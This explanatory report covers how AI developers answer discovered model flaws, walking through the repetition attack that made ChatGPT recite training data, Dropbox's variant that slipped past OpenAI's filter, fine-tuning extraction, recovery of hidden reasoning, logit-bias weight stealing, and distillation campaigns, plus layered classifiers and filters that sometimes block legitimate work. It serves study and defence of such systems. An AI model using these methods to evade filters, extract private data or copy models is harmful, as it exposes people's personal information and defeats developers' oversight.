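# Blocking Prompts Instead of Fixing Models: How AI Companies Respond to Discovered Flaws

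## What is the difference between blocking a prompt and fixing a model?

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and changed only by further training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chatbots, and users and researchers keep finding flaws in them. Some models repeat private data memorised during training. Some give dangerous instructions in response to a jailbreak, a prompting technique that bypasses a model's safeguards.

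A developer that learns of such a flaw can respond in two broad ways. Retraining is any further training that changes the model's weights, from a brief adjustment (a "fine-tune") to building an entirely new model. An input restriction forbids, blocks, limits or punishes certain prompts and leaves the weights unchanged. Users may be unable to tell which response the developer chose, because either can cause a request that used to work to fail. The difference is whether the model behind the refusal has changed, and understanding this requires knowing how a chatbot handles a request.

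### The layers around a model

Most chatbot services require an account, and anyone who opens one accepts the company's terms of service, which are a contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this contract from the usage policy, the company's list of permitted and forbidden uses. Breaching the usage policy also breaches the terms, and the company can respond by closing the account or taking legal action. For example, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to follow its usage policies and let the company suspend those who don't. Its *Usage policies* (2026) forbid, among other things, distributing people's private information without their authorization. Such rules can discourage a user from asking a chatbot for a private person's phone number, but they don't change what the chatbot does when a user ignores the rules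 or has never read them.

The next measure is a rate limit, which caps how many requests or conversation turns a user may make in a period. It applies regardless of what the requests contain, so it slows down someone who needs ten thousand attempts but not someone who needs only one.

The prompt then reaches an input filter. The filter may be a blocklist, which makes the system refuse any prompt containing a listed word or pattern, or a classifier, a separate trained model that determines whether a prompt or an answer should go through. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a filter that flags a request for the chemical formula of smallpox, so that the model never receives it. An input filter controls which prompts reach the model but doesn't change how the model would answer the ones that get through.

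The system adds the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to every prompt that passes. The model processes these instructions together with the user's words, so they influence the answer, though Bogen and colleagues describe them as generally imprecise. Their great advantage is that developers can change them quickly. For models that operate a computer on a user's behalf, OpenAI puts the rules on when to ask for confirmation in the system message. One benefit listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is that the company can rapidly update the policy if it identifies a problem.

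The weights come into play only at this stage. They hold whatever the model has memorised and any tendency to refuse that it learned in training, and a developer can change either only by changing the weights. Finally, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. It can withhold a phone number, but only after the model has produced it. Like an input filter, which acts on prompts, an output filter leaves the weights unchanged.

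Real systems have more parts than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a second, slower model, which blocks answers that break the rules. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor patterns inside the model while it is computing. If the model seems about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has run. OpenAI trains the model's own refusals in biology separately from these classifiers, so that a prompt that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other. OpenAI may also apply stricter filtering to accounts that set off the monitors, or ban them.

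### Exploits and vulnerabilities

In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output training text it had memorised by asking it to repeat a single word forever. To explain what a fix would involve, they borrowed a distinction from computer security between a vulnerability, the underlying flaw that makes an attack possible, and an exploit, one particular way of triggering that flaw. The exploit here was the request for endless repetition. The model had two vulnerabilities: it had memorised a significant part of its training text, and an odd enough prompt could make it revert from chatbot behaviour to reciting that text. A filter that drops prompts repeating a word many times would stop the exploit, but both vulnerabilities would remain, and an entirely different prompt might trigger them again.

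The researchers illustrated this with databases. Many websites look up records by sending commands to a database, and a carelessly written program builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor can therefore type a fragment of code instead of a name and run their own command, such as one that deletes a whole table of records. The site's owner can put a firewall in front of the program to drop every request that contains the words of that command. This stops that attack, but the program still has the flaw, and an attacker who finds another route to the same result will get through. To fix the flaw, the owner has to rewrite the program so that the database treats a visitor's text as data and never as a command.

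The comparison with a database program works better for blocking prompts than for fixing models. A programmer can find the faulty line of code and rewrite it, but a model has no such line. Bogen and colleagues explain that nobody can cleanly locate a specific piece of information in a model's weights and delete it the way one would delete a database entry. A model that has memorised too much therefore has no easy, well-understood repair, which probably partly explains why developers block prompts instead.

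Retraining a model, however, does not necessarily fix the vulnerability. The researchers noted that OpenAI could also train ChatGPT to refuse to repeat a word forever, but they counted this too as a patch for the exploit. Such training would change the model's weights without removing the memorised text.

Before the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute carried out several rounds of red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. In every round, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour. OpenAI reports that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, and that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

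### From a ban to a withdrawal

Suppose a model's training text included an old club newsletter with a retired teacher's private mobile number, and the model recites the number when asked in a particular roundabout way. The table lists the developer's options, from the one furthest from the flaw to withdrawing the model entirely.

| Response | Is the number still in the weights? | Who could still obtain it? |
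|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban | Yes | Anyone who ignores the rule or stumbles on the number by accident |
| Account suspension | Yes | Every other user, and the suspended one through a new account |
| Rate limit | Yes | Anyone who needs only a few attempts |
| Blocklist | Yes | Anyone who finds a wording that is not on the list |
| Classifier | Yes | Anyone whose request the classifier misjudges |
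| System-prompt instruction | Yes | Anyone whose prompt outweighs the instruction |
| Retraining to refuse | Probably | Anyone with a jailbreak that the training did not cover |
| Change of training data, then a new model | No, if the developer found every copy | Users of the old model; with the new one, someone who gets it by inference or chance |
| Withdrawal of the model | Yes, in any copy that survives | Anyone who holds such a copy |

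Bans, suspensions and rate limits restrict users, regardless of what the model contains. Suspension also comes too late, because the user already has the information. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge can be used for attack and defence.

If the developer puts the roundabout request on a blocklist, other requests can still produce the number. The developer could instead list the number itself and check every answer for it, but would then have to keep some record of the number it wants to remove. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about copyrighted characters, noting that a filter can only catch Spiderman if something in the system has learned what Spiderman looks like.

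The developer could instead put the teacher's name on a blocklist, as OpenAI has done with the names of some real people. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) reported that a hard-coded filter ended the conversation whenever one of a handful of names came up. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. The same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, the interface through which programmers reach its models. The filter was evidently part of the ChatGPT product, so programmers using the API bypassed it automatically.

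A classifier can recognise a paraphrase that is not on any list of blocked prompts. Although the classifier is itself a trained model, it counts as an input restriction because training it leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. A system-prompt instruction never to give out private numbers acts closer to the flaw, because the chatbot itself processes the instruction. However, the user's text also influences the response and can counteract the instruction.

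Retraining changes the model's weights and can have a large effect on its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company mainly improved the layers around the model for GPT-5.6, then improved the model itself for GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But a model that does not recite the teacher's number may still contain it. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's answers, and later work suggests that developers usually achieve only suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of "unlearning" methods for language models, finds that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee and presents suppression as the more practical goal. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods by intervening in a model's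 inner layers to see whether the supposedly forgotten information would come back. With most of the methods, much of it did. The experiment used models that sort images rather than chatbots, so the result is only suggestive here, but it shows that a model can stop giving out information without that information having been deleted.

To be confident that the number is out of the weights, the developer has to remove the newsletter from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which Bogen and colleagues call often prohibitively expensive. It is cheaper to clean the data before training the next model, which the developer already plans to build. OpenAI (2025) describes a tool that masks names and phone numbers in training data. OpenAI has also explained that simple pattern matching is not enough because it often misses subtler personal information, though it handles fixed formats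 such as phone numbers well in narrow cases.

Even a perfectly cleaned model has learned from other phone numbers what they look like, so it may generate one that was not in its training data, as Bogen and colleagues note. For the teacher, this is a much smaller danger than a model that has memorized the number.

Withdrawing a model ends all access through the company's own service, but if the company had published the weights, it cannot recall the copies that other people downloaded. Withdrawal is also a drastic step for one phone number. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but Bogen and colleagues consider it an extreme reading of that law to require deleting a whole model at one person's request.

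### Three tests for any response

A careful classifier may well protect the teacher better than a hasty fine-tune aimed at a single prompt, so a measure's place in this order does not show how well it works. Three tests allow a fairer comparison.

A defence against one wording of a prompt is of little use if another wording gets past it. 404 Media found that ChatGPT's name filter held even when users asked for a blocked name in convoluted ways, such as having the chatbot read it backwards. That makes sense for a filter on output, because the name appears in the answer however the user disguises the question. A blocklist that checked only prompts would have missed these disguised requests.

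A prompt filter can block harmless requests, known as false positives, and OpenAI's name filter produced many of them. One blocked name was David Mayer, which many people share. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who has a student of that name and wants help sorting a class list. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block. The filter also created a way to disrupt other people's sessions, because a blocked name hidden in faint lettering in an image could halt them. Newer safeguards can interfere with legitimate work too. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop such work, including defensive cybersecurity.

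**Can outsiders tell the difference?** When a request fails, the user sees little more than a refusal. Longpre and colleagues observe that researchers struggle to tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model itself declined, or the interface cut off the answer. Developers can find out by turning the filters off. OpenAI ran jailbreak tests on Astra with the production safeguards off, which measured the model's own resistance separately from that of the filters. Outsiders could make a similar comparison for the blocked names only because the API lacked the filter. When no unfiltered version is available, anyone who wants to know whether the teacher's number is still in the weights has to try to extract it. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who tries this without permission or a safe harbor (a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow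 agreed rules) risks losing their account.

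## What did OpenAI do when researchers extracted ChatGPT's training data?

In 2023, ten researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities used a word-repetition attack to extract training data from ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the prompt they had used. Engineers at Dropbox then found a variant that still worked, and OpenAI blocked that too. Outsiders recorded and dated most of these steps, so the case shows unusually clearly what a company changes when it patches an exploit.

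### Memorisation and divergence

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. It learns only general patterns from most passages, but it learns some word for word, particularly those that appear many times. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) count a passage of at least 50 tokens (about 38 words) as memorised if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it exactly. They chose that length by comparing recent news articles with an older training dataset. They found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe.

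By this measure, models without chat training routinely leak training data. When the researchers gave a range of these models random five-token snippets of Wikipedia to continue, about 0.03% to 1.4% of the output tokens belonged to memorised passages. The same method seemed to fail on gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT they studied, where the figure was only 0.02%. But the figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model without the conversational tuning.

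The gap probably comes from how OpenAI turns a text predictor into a chatbot. It trains the model further to answer as a helpful assistant and to decline some requests. The service also puts the user's words inside a template, so the model starts a reply instead of continuing the user's text. Both make the model less likely to recite training data, but the memorised passages stay in the weights.

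Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly defeated both. The model would write "poem" several hundred times and then "diverge", producing unrelated text in the style of ordinary web pages. Much of this was nonsense, but a small fraction matched existing text exactly. One response included the email signature of a real company founder, with a phone number and an email address.

Nasr and colleagues could only partly explain why this happened. In their tests, the trick worked only with single-token words. They measured the effect on the instruct model because OpenAI published that model's probabilities. After about 250 repetitions of a single-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions.

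The researchers suspected that a special marker used in training caused the model to abandon the conversation. Developers join many documents into one long training example and put this marker between them, so the model learns to disregard everything before it. A long run of one token may have a similar effect. The researchers found some support for this in LLaMA 7B, a model whose inner workings they could inspect. As a token repeated, the model's internal signals came to resemble those for its start-of-text marker. But LLaMA 7B did not emit training data when it diverged, so the marker explains, at best, why a model abandons the conversation. The researchers speculated that ChatGPT then recited so much because OpenAI had trained it on the same text many times.

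### What the attack recovered

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers needed another way to tell memorised text from newly generated text. They merged four large public datasets into a nine-terabyte collection of web text and indexed it to find exact matches quickly. The searches for the whole study, which also covered other models, took three weeks on one large machine. This method undercounts memorised text because the collection is only a stand-in for OpenAI's data. The researchers found memorised text in 150 of 494 outputs when they checked by hand with Google, but in only 70 when they searched the collection.

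About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, several megabytes in all. ChatGPT emitted training data about 150 times as often as it did under the Wikipedia prompts, and in the strongest setting over 5% of its output was copied verbatim. Using the word "company" in the prompt produced over 164 times as much memorised text as using "know". The longest passage, a website's terms of service, ran to more than 4,000 characters.

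Of 15,000 outputs that the researchers labelled, 16.9% contained memorised personal information such as phone numbers, addresses, or names with birthdays. In a later version of the study, they used automatic pattern matching to count only phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 9.5% of outputs. Much of this information was already on the public web, where the researchers had verified it, but the people concerned had not agreed to have a chatbot repeat it.

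How much more training data the model had memorized is less certain. A standard statistical estimate gave at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but Nasr and colleagues considered their sample far too small for that method. They preferred a guess of around a gigabyte of text, which assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new memorized passages at a rate similar to GPT-Neo, an open model.

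Another experiment helps explain why OpenAI might have missed the problem. The researchers gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it with the repetition attack. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 3.5% of cases, while the instruct model did so in 75%. A developer who tested only the chatbot, and only with natural prompts, would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

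### The first patch

On July 11, 2023, while working on a different paper, Milad Nasr happened to notice that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt contained a repeated word. On July 31, his team compared the strange output with a public dataset and found long matching passages, which showed that it included training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after the 90 days that security researchers usually give a company to deal with a flaw.

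Nasr and colleagues note that several people independently found the same trick in early August but didn't realise that the output was training data. In April, Dropbox's security engineers had found a related problem in which long repeated sequences of characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye* that Dropbox published this finding over the summer, but that they first saw OpenAI deploy a control against repeated tokens only around the time of the November study.

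By the time the finding was published, the original request no longer worked on ChatGPT. When a 404 Media reporter tried it for *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused. Nasr and colleagues wrote that they believed it was now safe to share the finding and thanked OpenAI for its "collaboration in mitigating the vulnerability", but did not describe what OpenAI had done.

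Within about a week, users began to see warnings when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT now flagged the request as a breach of its rules. In a test for Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation*, ChatGPT warned that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service". OpenAI declined to tell Neowin whether the request was a violation.

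Other users got refusals that didn't mention policy. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* described Business Insider tests in which ChatGPT's stated reasons for declining were that it could not perform unending tasks, that the repetition would have no value, and that the request might seem "spammy". None of these reasons concerned training data. They are also weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a chatbot can generate a plausible explanation for a restriction without any information about why its developer imposed it.

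### Which rule did the request break?

OpenAI's terms in force at the time, dated March 14, 2023, did not mention repetition. The closest rule banned using "any automated or programmatic method to extract data or output from the Services" (OpenAI, 2023). A person who types one sentence into a chat window is not using an automated method in any ordinary sense. The researchers did send their requests by program, but through the API, and the clause allowed extraction "as permitted through the API". The terms did not specify what that permission covered, so the clause may not have applied to the researchers either.

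OpenAI could also rely on broader rules in the same terms. They prohibited attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its models, which on a broad reading might include training data. They also let OpenAI suspend anyone whose use posed a security risk to the company or a third party. But users who discovered a vulnerability were required to report it promptly with details. Someone who noticed ChatGPT reciting a stranger's phone number therefore had a contractual duty to tell OpenAI, even though the on-screen warning suggested that their prompt might have been a violation.

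OpenAI was already rewriting these terms when the study came out. *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023) describes a version dated November 14, two weeks earlier, that added a ban on circumventing the services' security measures. According to OpenAI's *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*, the changes took effect on January 31, 2024. Nothing in the revision singles out this attack, and it also dealt with unrelated matters such as appeals against suspension. But OpenAI had known about the attack since August, so the ban may have been a response to it.

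The new ban nevertheless affected anyone testing a patch. OpenAI's current terms still do not mention repetition, but they forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Once OpenAI starts filtering a request, a user who rewords it to get past the filter may be breaking that rule, even if nothing forbade the original request. In its separate terms for businesses and programmers, OpenAI (2023) again barred extracting data "other than as permitted through the APIs".

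### The gap in the filter

The warning appeared in ChatGPT. In the API, OpenAI used a filter that rejected prompts containing too many repetitions of a single token. Breitenbach and Wood documented the filter on January 4, 2024, when the API refused a prompt that repeated one short word. It is unclear when OpenAI introduced the filter, because they write in one place that it came after the study's publication and in another that it had begun by then.

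OpenAI's filter closely matched the published attack. It covered only repeated single tokens, and Nasr and colleagues had reported that words of more than one token never caused ChatGPT to diverge in their tests. Breitenbach and Wood, at Dropbox, found that two-token sequences repeated thousands of times passed the filter and still made the models diverge. Their result may differ because they put the repetitions into the prompt, whereas Nasr and colleagues mostly asked the model to do the repeating.

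On January 8, one such sequence made GPT-3.5 reproduce parts of the public documentation for a programming tool. A day later, another made GPT-4 output a passage from the Book of Genesis. The 2023 study had not shown that GPT-4, then OpenAI's more capable model, was vulnerable to the attack.

The evidence for Dropbox's variant is weaker than for the original attack. The four matching sentences in the GPT-3.5 output contained stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens. These total more than 100 tokens, which makes coincidence very unlikely, but none reaches the 50-token run that Nasr and colleagues required. The Genesis passage was close to a 2016 edition of the English Standard Version but did not match it exactly, and it did not appear every time. Neither text was private, and many copies of the Bible are online. Dropbox had shown that the filter could be evaded and that some memorised text would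 follow, but not that the new variant leaked personal data at close to the earlier rate. OpenAI confirmed both findings as training data extraction vulnerabilities.

Dropbox reported the problem on January 24, and by January 29 OpenAI had widened the filter to block repeated sequences of several tokens. Training a new model takes much longer than five days, which helps explain the appeal of this kind of repair.

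The second patch also had a gap, because a filter can count repetitions in a prompt but not the ones a short prompt asks the model to produce. Earlier in January, Dropbox had asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-word phrase forever, and the model kept going until the connection timed out after ten minutes. The model did not diverge, but the request tied up OpenAI's computers with little effort from the user. On January 29 the same request still reached the model, but a new time limit on OpenAI's servers ended it. OpenAI had added that limit without confirming that the long-running requests were a bug.

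### Harmless prompts in the same net

Repetition is common in ordinary data, so the filter also blocked people who weren't trying to extract training data. On OpenAI's developer forum, programmers reported an error about "repetitive patterns in your prompt", which most likely came from this filter or a successor. In the thread *openAI API Error*, one was extracting information from scraped web pages. Another was summarising speech transcripts in which the transcription software had repeated the same phrase because the audio signal was weak. A third traced the error to long stretches of blank space in user-uploaded documents.

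The error could affect far more than a single prompt. A developer in the thread *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns* was processing about 100,000 inputs in files of 10,000, and two of the ten files failed. Several people in the thread asked OpenAI for an explanation. Others worked out that the text they had inserted into the prompt caused the error, which was not clear from the error message.

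They also began to work out what the filter blocked. In *Repetitive prompt error 400*, a user reported that a message of two or three tokens triggered the error after about 200 repetitions, while a somewhat longer phrase passed even when repeated far more often. This suggests that OpenAI was still screening for short repeating patterns, and that a programmer trying to fix a broken script could find out roughly where the screening stopped. It does not show that the longer phrase could extract training data, and the user received only a harmless remark about the number of greetings.

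### A second attack without repetition

The clearest evidence about what remained in the weights came from an attack that did not use repetition. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a revised version of the 2023 study, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. They prepared 1,000 examples in which the user's message was the first few tokens of a text and the desired reply was the whole text. This taught the model to continue text again, as it had done before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot.

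The researchers then prompted the fine-tuned models with 1,000 random snippets of Wikipedia, a method that had previously recovered almost nothing from ChatGPT. The fine-tuning examples worked best when they were passages the researchers had already extracted with the repetition attack.

| Model | Memorised share of output before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on extracted passages | Approximate cost of the fine-tuning experiment |
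|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 16.9% | $3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 11.4% | $30 |

To exclude text that the models were merely repeating from the new examples, the researchers counted only passages that matched their web collection and did not appear in the fine-tuning data. A thousand examples could not have taught the models the exact wording of other documents, so that wording must already have been in the weights.

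Fine-tuning also let an attacker target particular documents, which the repetition attack did not allow. Given the opening of a document, a fine-tuned model would often continue it, and the researchers reconstructed parts of several New York Times articles this way with GPT-4. In a test of published books, GPT-3.5 reproduced at least the next 50 tokens exactly for about 4% of the excerpts. The fine-tuning attack exposed much less contact information than the repetition attack, with GPT-3.5 producing four phone numbers or email addresses in the main test and GPT-4 producing two.

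An input filter for repeated words would not stop the fine-tuning attack, because its prompts contain no repetition. Nasr and colleagues reported that OpenAI had patched their particular repetition attack, but they thought the fine-tuning attack would be harder to stop without significant changes to the fine-tuning service. OpenAI helped with the research by giving the team free credits and access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, which was not generally available.

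All 12 open models the team tested also diverged to some extent, though they rarely recited training text when they did. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent responses were memorised, and they came from 23 documents. Divergence was therefore a common problem, but ChatGPT in 2023 recited training text unusually often when it diverged.

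### What OpenAI may have changed inside the model

The evidence is strongest for the API filter. Dropbox saw it reject prompts, found the gap in it and later saw the gap close. The error messages labeled the prompts invalid requests, which suggests a check outside the model. The changes to ChatGPT are harder to identify. The policy warning appears to have come from a separate moderation system, while the varied wording of the plain refusals suggests that the model wrote them. OpenAI could have caused those refusals by retraining the model or adding a line to the system prompt.

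There is no sign that OpenAI removed the memorised text from the models it was then offering. The researchers developed their attacks in late 2023 and early 2024, while OpenAI was introducing and widening its filter, and the fine-tuned models still produced large amounts of training data. OpenAI may have trained later models on cleaner data or taught them to resist extraction, but the studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cannot show whether it did.

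Newer tests show that extraction has become harder, but not impossible, on at least one OpenAI model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to recover copyrighted books from commercial systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts than other systems, 20 times as many in one example. It eventually refused to continue, after researchers had recovered about 4% of a book nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 may have memorised less of the book, or its safeguards may have blocked most of the text. OpenAI has released newer models since these tests.

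## What happens when users try to extract hidden reasoning or copy the model?

OpenAI would have lost little by deleting the phone numbers that ChatGPT recited in 2023, because the model had no use for them. Other leaks expose things the company needs to keep. A reasoning model needs its step-by-step reasoning to solve hard problems, it cannot run without its weights, and customers pay for its skills. Retraining cannot remove any of these without damaging the product, so the developer has to control what the system reveals and to whom.

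### The o1 warnings

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. ChatGPT showed users only a summary of this reasoning, written by a second model. Some users tried to get o1 to reveal the full chain of thought, and OpenAI emailed them a warning. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that the emails accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and said they could lose access to the model after further violations.

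One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, which pay people to report flaws. His email appeared in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024). Some users thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had set off the warnings, while others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. If either group was right, OpenAI was flagging people for mentioning the feature it was advertising, even if they weren't trying to extract anything.

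OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the reasoning. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of what the model was "thinking", which works only if the company does not train the model to keep that text presentable. But unfiltered reasoning may break OpenAI's content rules, and the company did not want users to see it. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals training their models on its reasoning. As a developer, he called the decision a step backwards because he could no longer see how the model had evaluated his prompts.

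OpenAI could monitor the model's reasoning even if users saw it too, so monitoring alone does not require hiding it. The argument for hiding it depends on what unfiltered reasoning might contain and on its value to competitors.

Hidden reasoning is still the norm in 2026. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all returned reasoning to programmers only in encrypted or summarised form and had trained their strongest models to refuse to disclose it. OpenAI's current terms ban bypassing safeguards, which would cover attempts to get around these measures.

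The researchers nevertheless recovered hidden reasoning from models at all three companies. The weakness was in how the companies' interfaces handled the encrypted text, so warning emails and better refusal training for the strongest models would not have fixed it. Willison noted that the same attacks stopped working after the researchers reported the problem.

### Stealing a layer of the weights

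Interface changes had already dealt with a different leak two years earlier. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary API customers could recover part of a model's weights. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind, several universities and OpenAI.

The attack exploited the last step of a language model's computation. By then, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. It multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, **W**, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

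This difference in size lets an attacker work out the width. If a model had a width of two and a vocabulary of a thousand tokens, it would compute all thousand scores for each prompt from just two numbers. Once an attacker had the score lists for two suitable prompts, the list for any third prompt would be a combination of those two lists. More generally, an attacker can collect score lists for many random prompts and count how many are independent of one another. That count stops rising at *h*. When the researchers tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the count levelled off at almost exactly that number.

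An attacker can also apply standard linear algebra to the same score lists to recover the layer's matrix, **W**, multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix, so the exact entries of **W** remain unknown.

Commercial APIs did not return full score lists. OpenAI's API gave the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it had a setting called logit bias that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers used it to push a few tokens at a time into the top five, read their log probabilities and subtract the bias they had added. They could reconstruct the complete list by repeating this across the vocabulary.

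| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiments in advance and confirmed that the widths were correct. At its request, the researchers withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they did not extract those models' final layers. They deleted the data from the attack.

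A single layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extract the layers beneath, but nobody had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed model of this kind.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers did not record which change each company made, but they described the main options. A company could remove logit bias entirely, which would stop every version of the attack they had devised. This would also inconvenience customers who use the setting for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output within a fixed format. A company could instead refuse requests for probabilities that also use logit bias. Customers would keep both features, but the attack would still be possible at about ten times the cost. A company could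 also add noise to the scores or limit how often a customer could use logit bias.

Some partial restrictions on the API would not have stopped the attack. The researchers designed a version for an API that returned only the most likely token's probability and allowed only a tiny fixed bias. They also found ways to carry out the attack without any probabilities, though these needed more queries.

The interface changes don't involve retraining or restrict what customers may ask about. In the database comparison, they are like rewriting the program rather than adding a firewall. The weights still have the mathematical property that made the attack possible, but outsiders can't exploit it if they can't see enough scores. The researchers also wondered whether such attacks were any more dangerous than copying a model through its ordinary answers, which has since become the companies' main complaint.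 OpenAI has since retired ada and babbage.

### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable, model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They object when competitors distil those models without permission, because a competitor can then acquire a skill for much less than it cost to develop.

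Prompts used to extract hidden reasoning or copy a model can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. But tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. A blocklist is of little use here, so companies look for patterns across accounts and ban the accounts involved.

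OpenAI began privately raising concerns about the practice shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee, OpenAI wrote that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. In a passage quoted by The News, OpenAI described accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, who had developed ways to disguise where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. FDD (2026), an American policy institute, noted that by OpenAI's account the copying had continued over the previous year.

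That month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. These resellers ran large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at a time, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect this kind of traffic, tightened identity checks on some types of account and begun sharing information with other developers.

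Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table compares the two sets of figures.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
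| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

SenseTime, the seventh company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Banning SenseTime's own accounts would not have prevented that.

These figures show that the bans announced in February did not end the copying, but copying may not have grown as fast as the figures did. Anthropic had more time to improve its detection, the figures cover different periods, and Moonshot and DeepSeek were also forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passing off its answers as their own models' work.

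### Did the copying stop?

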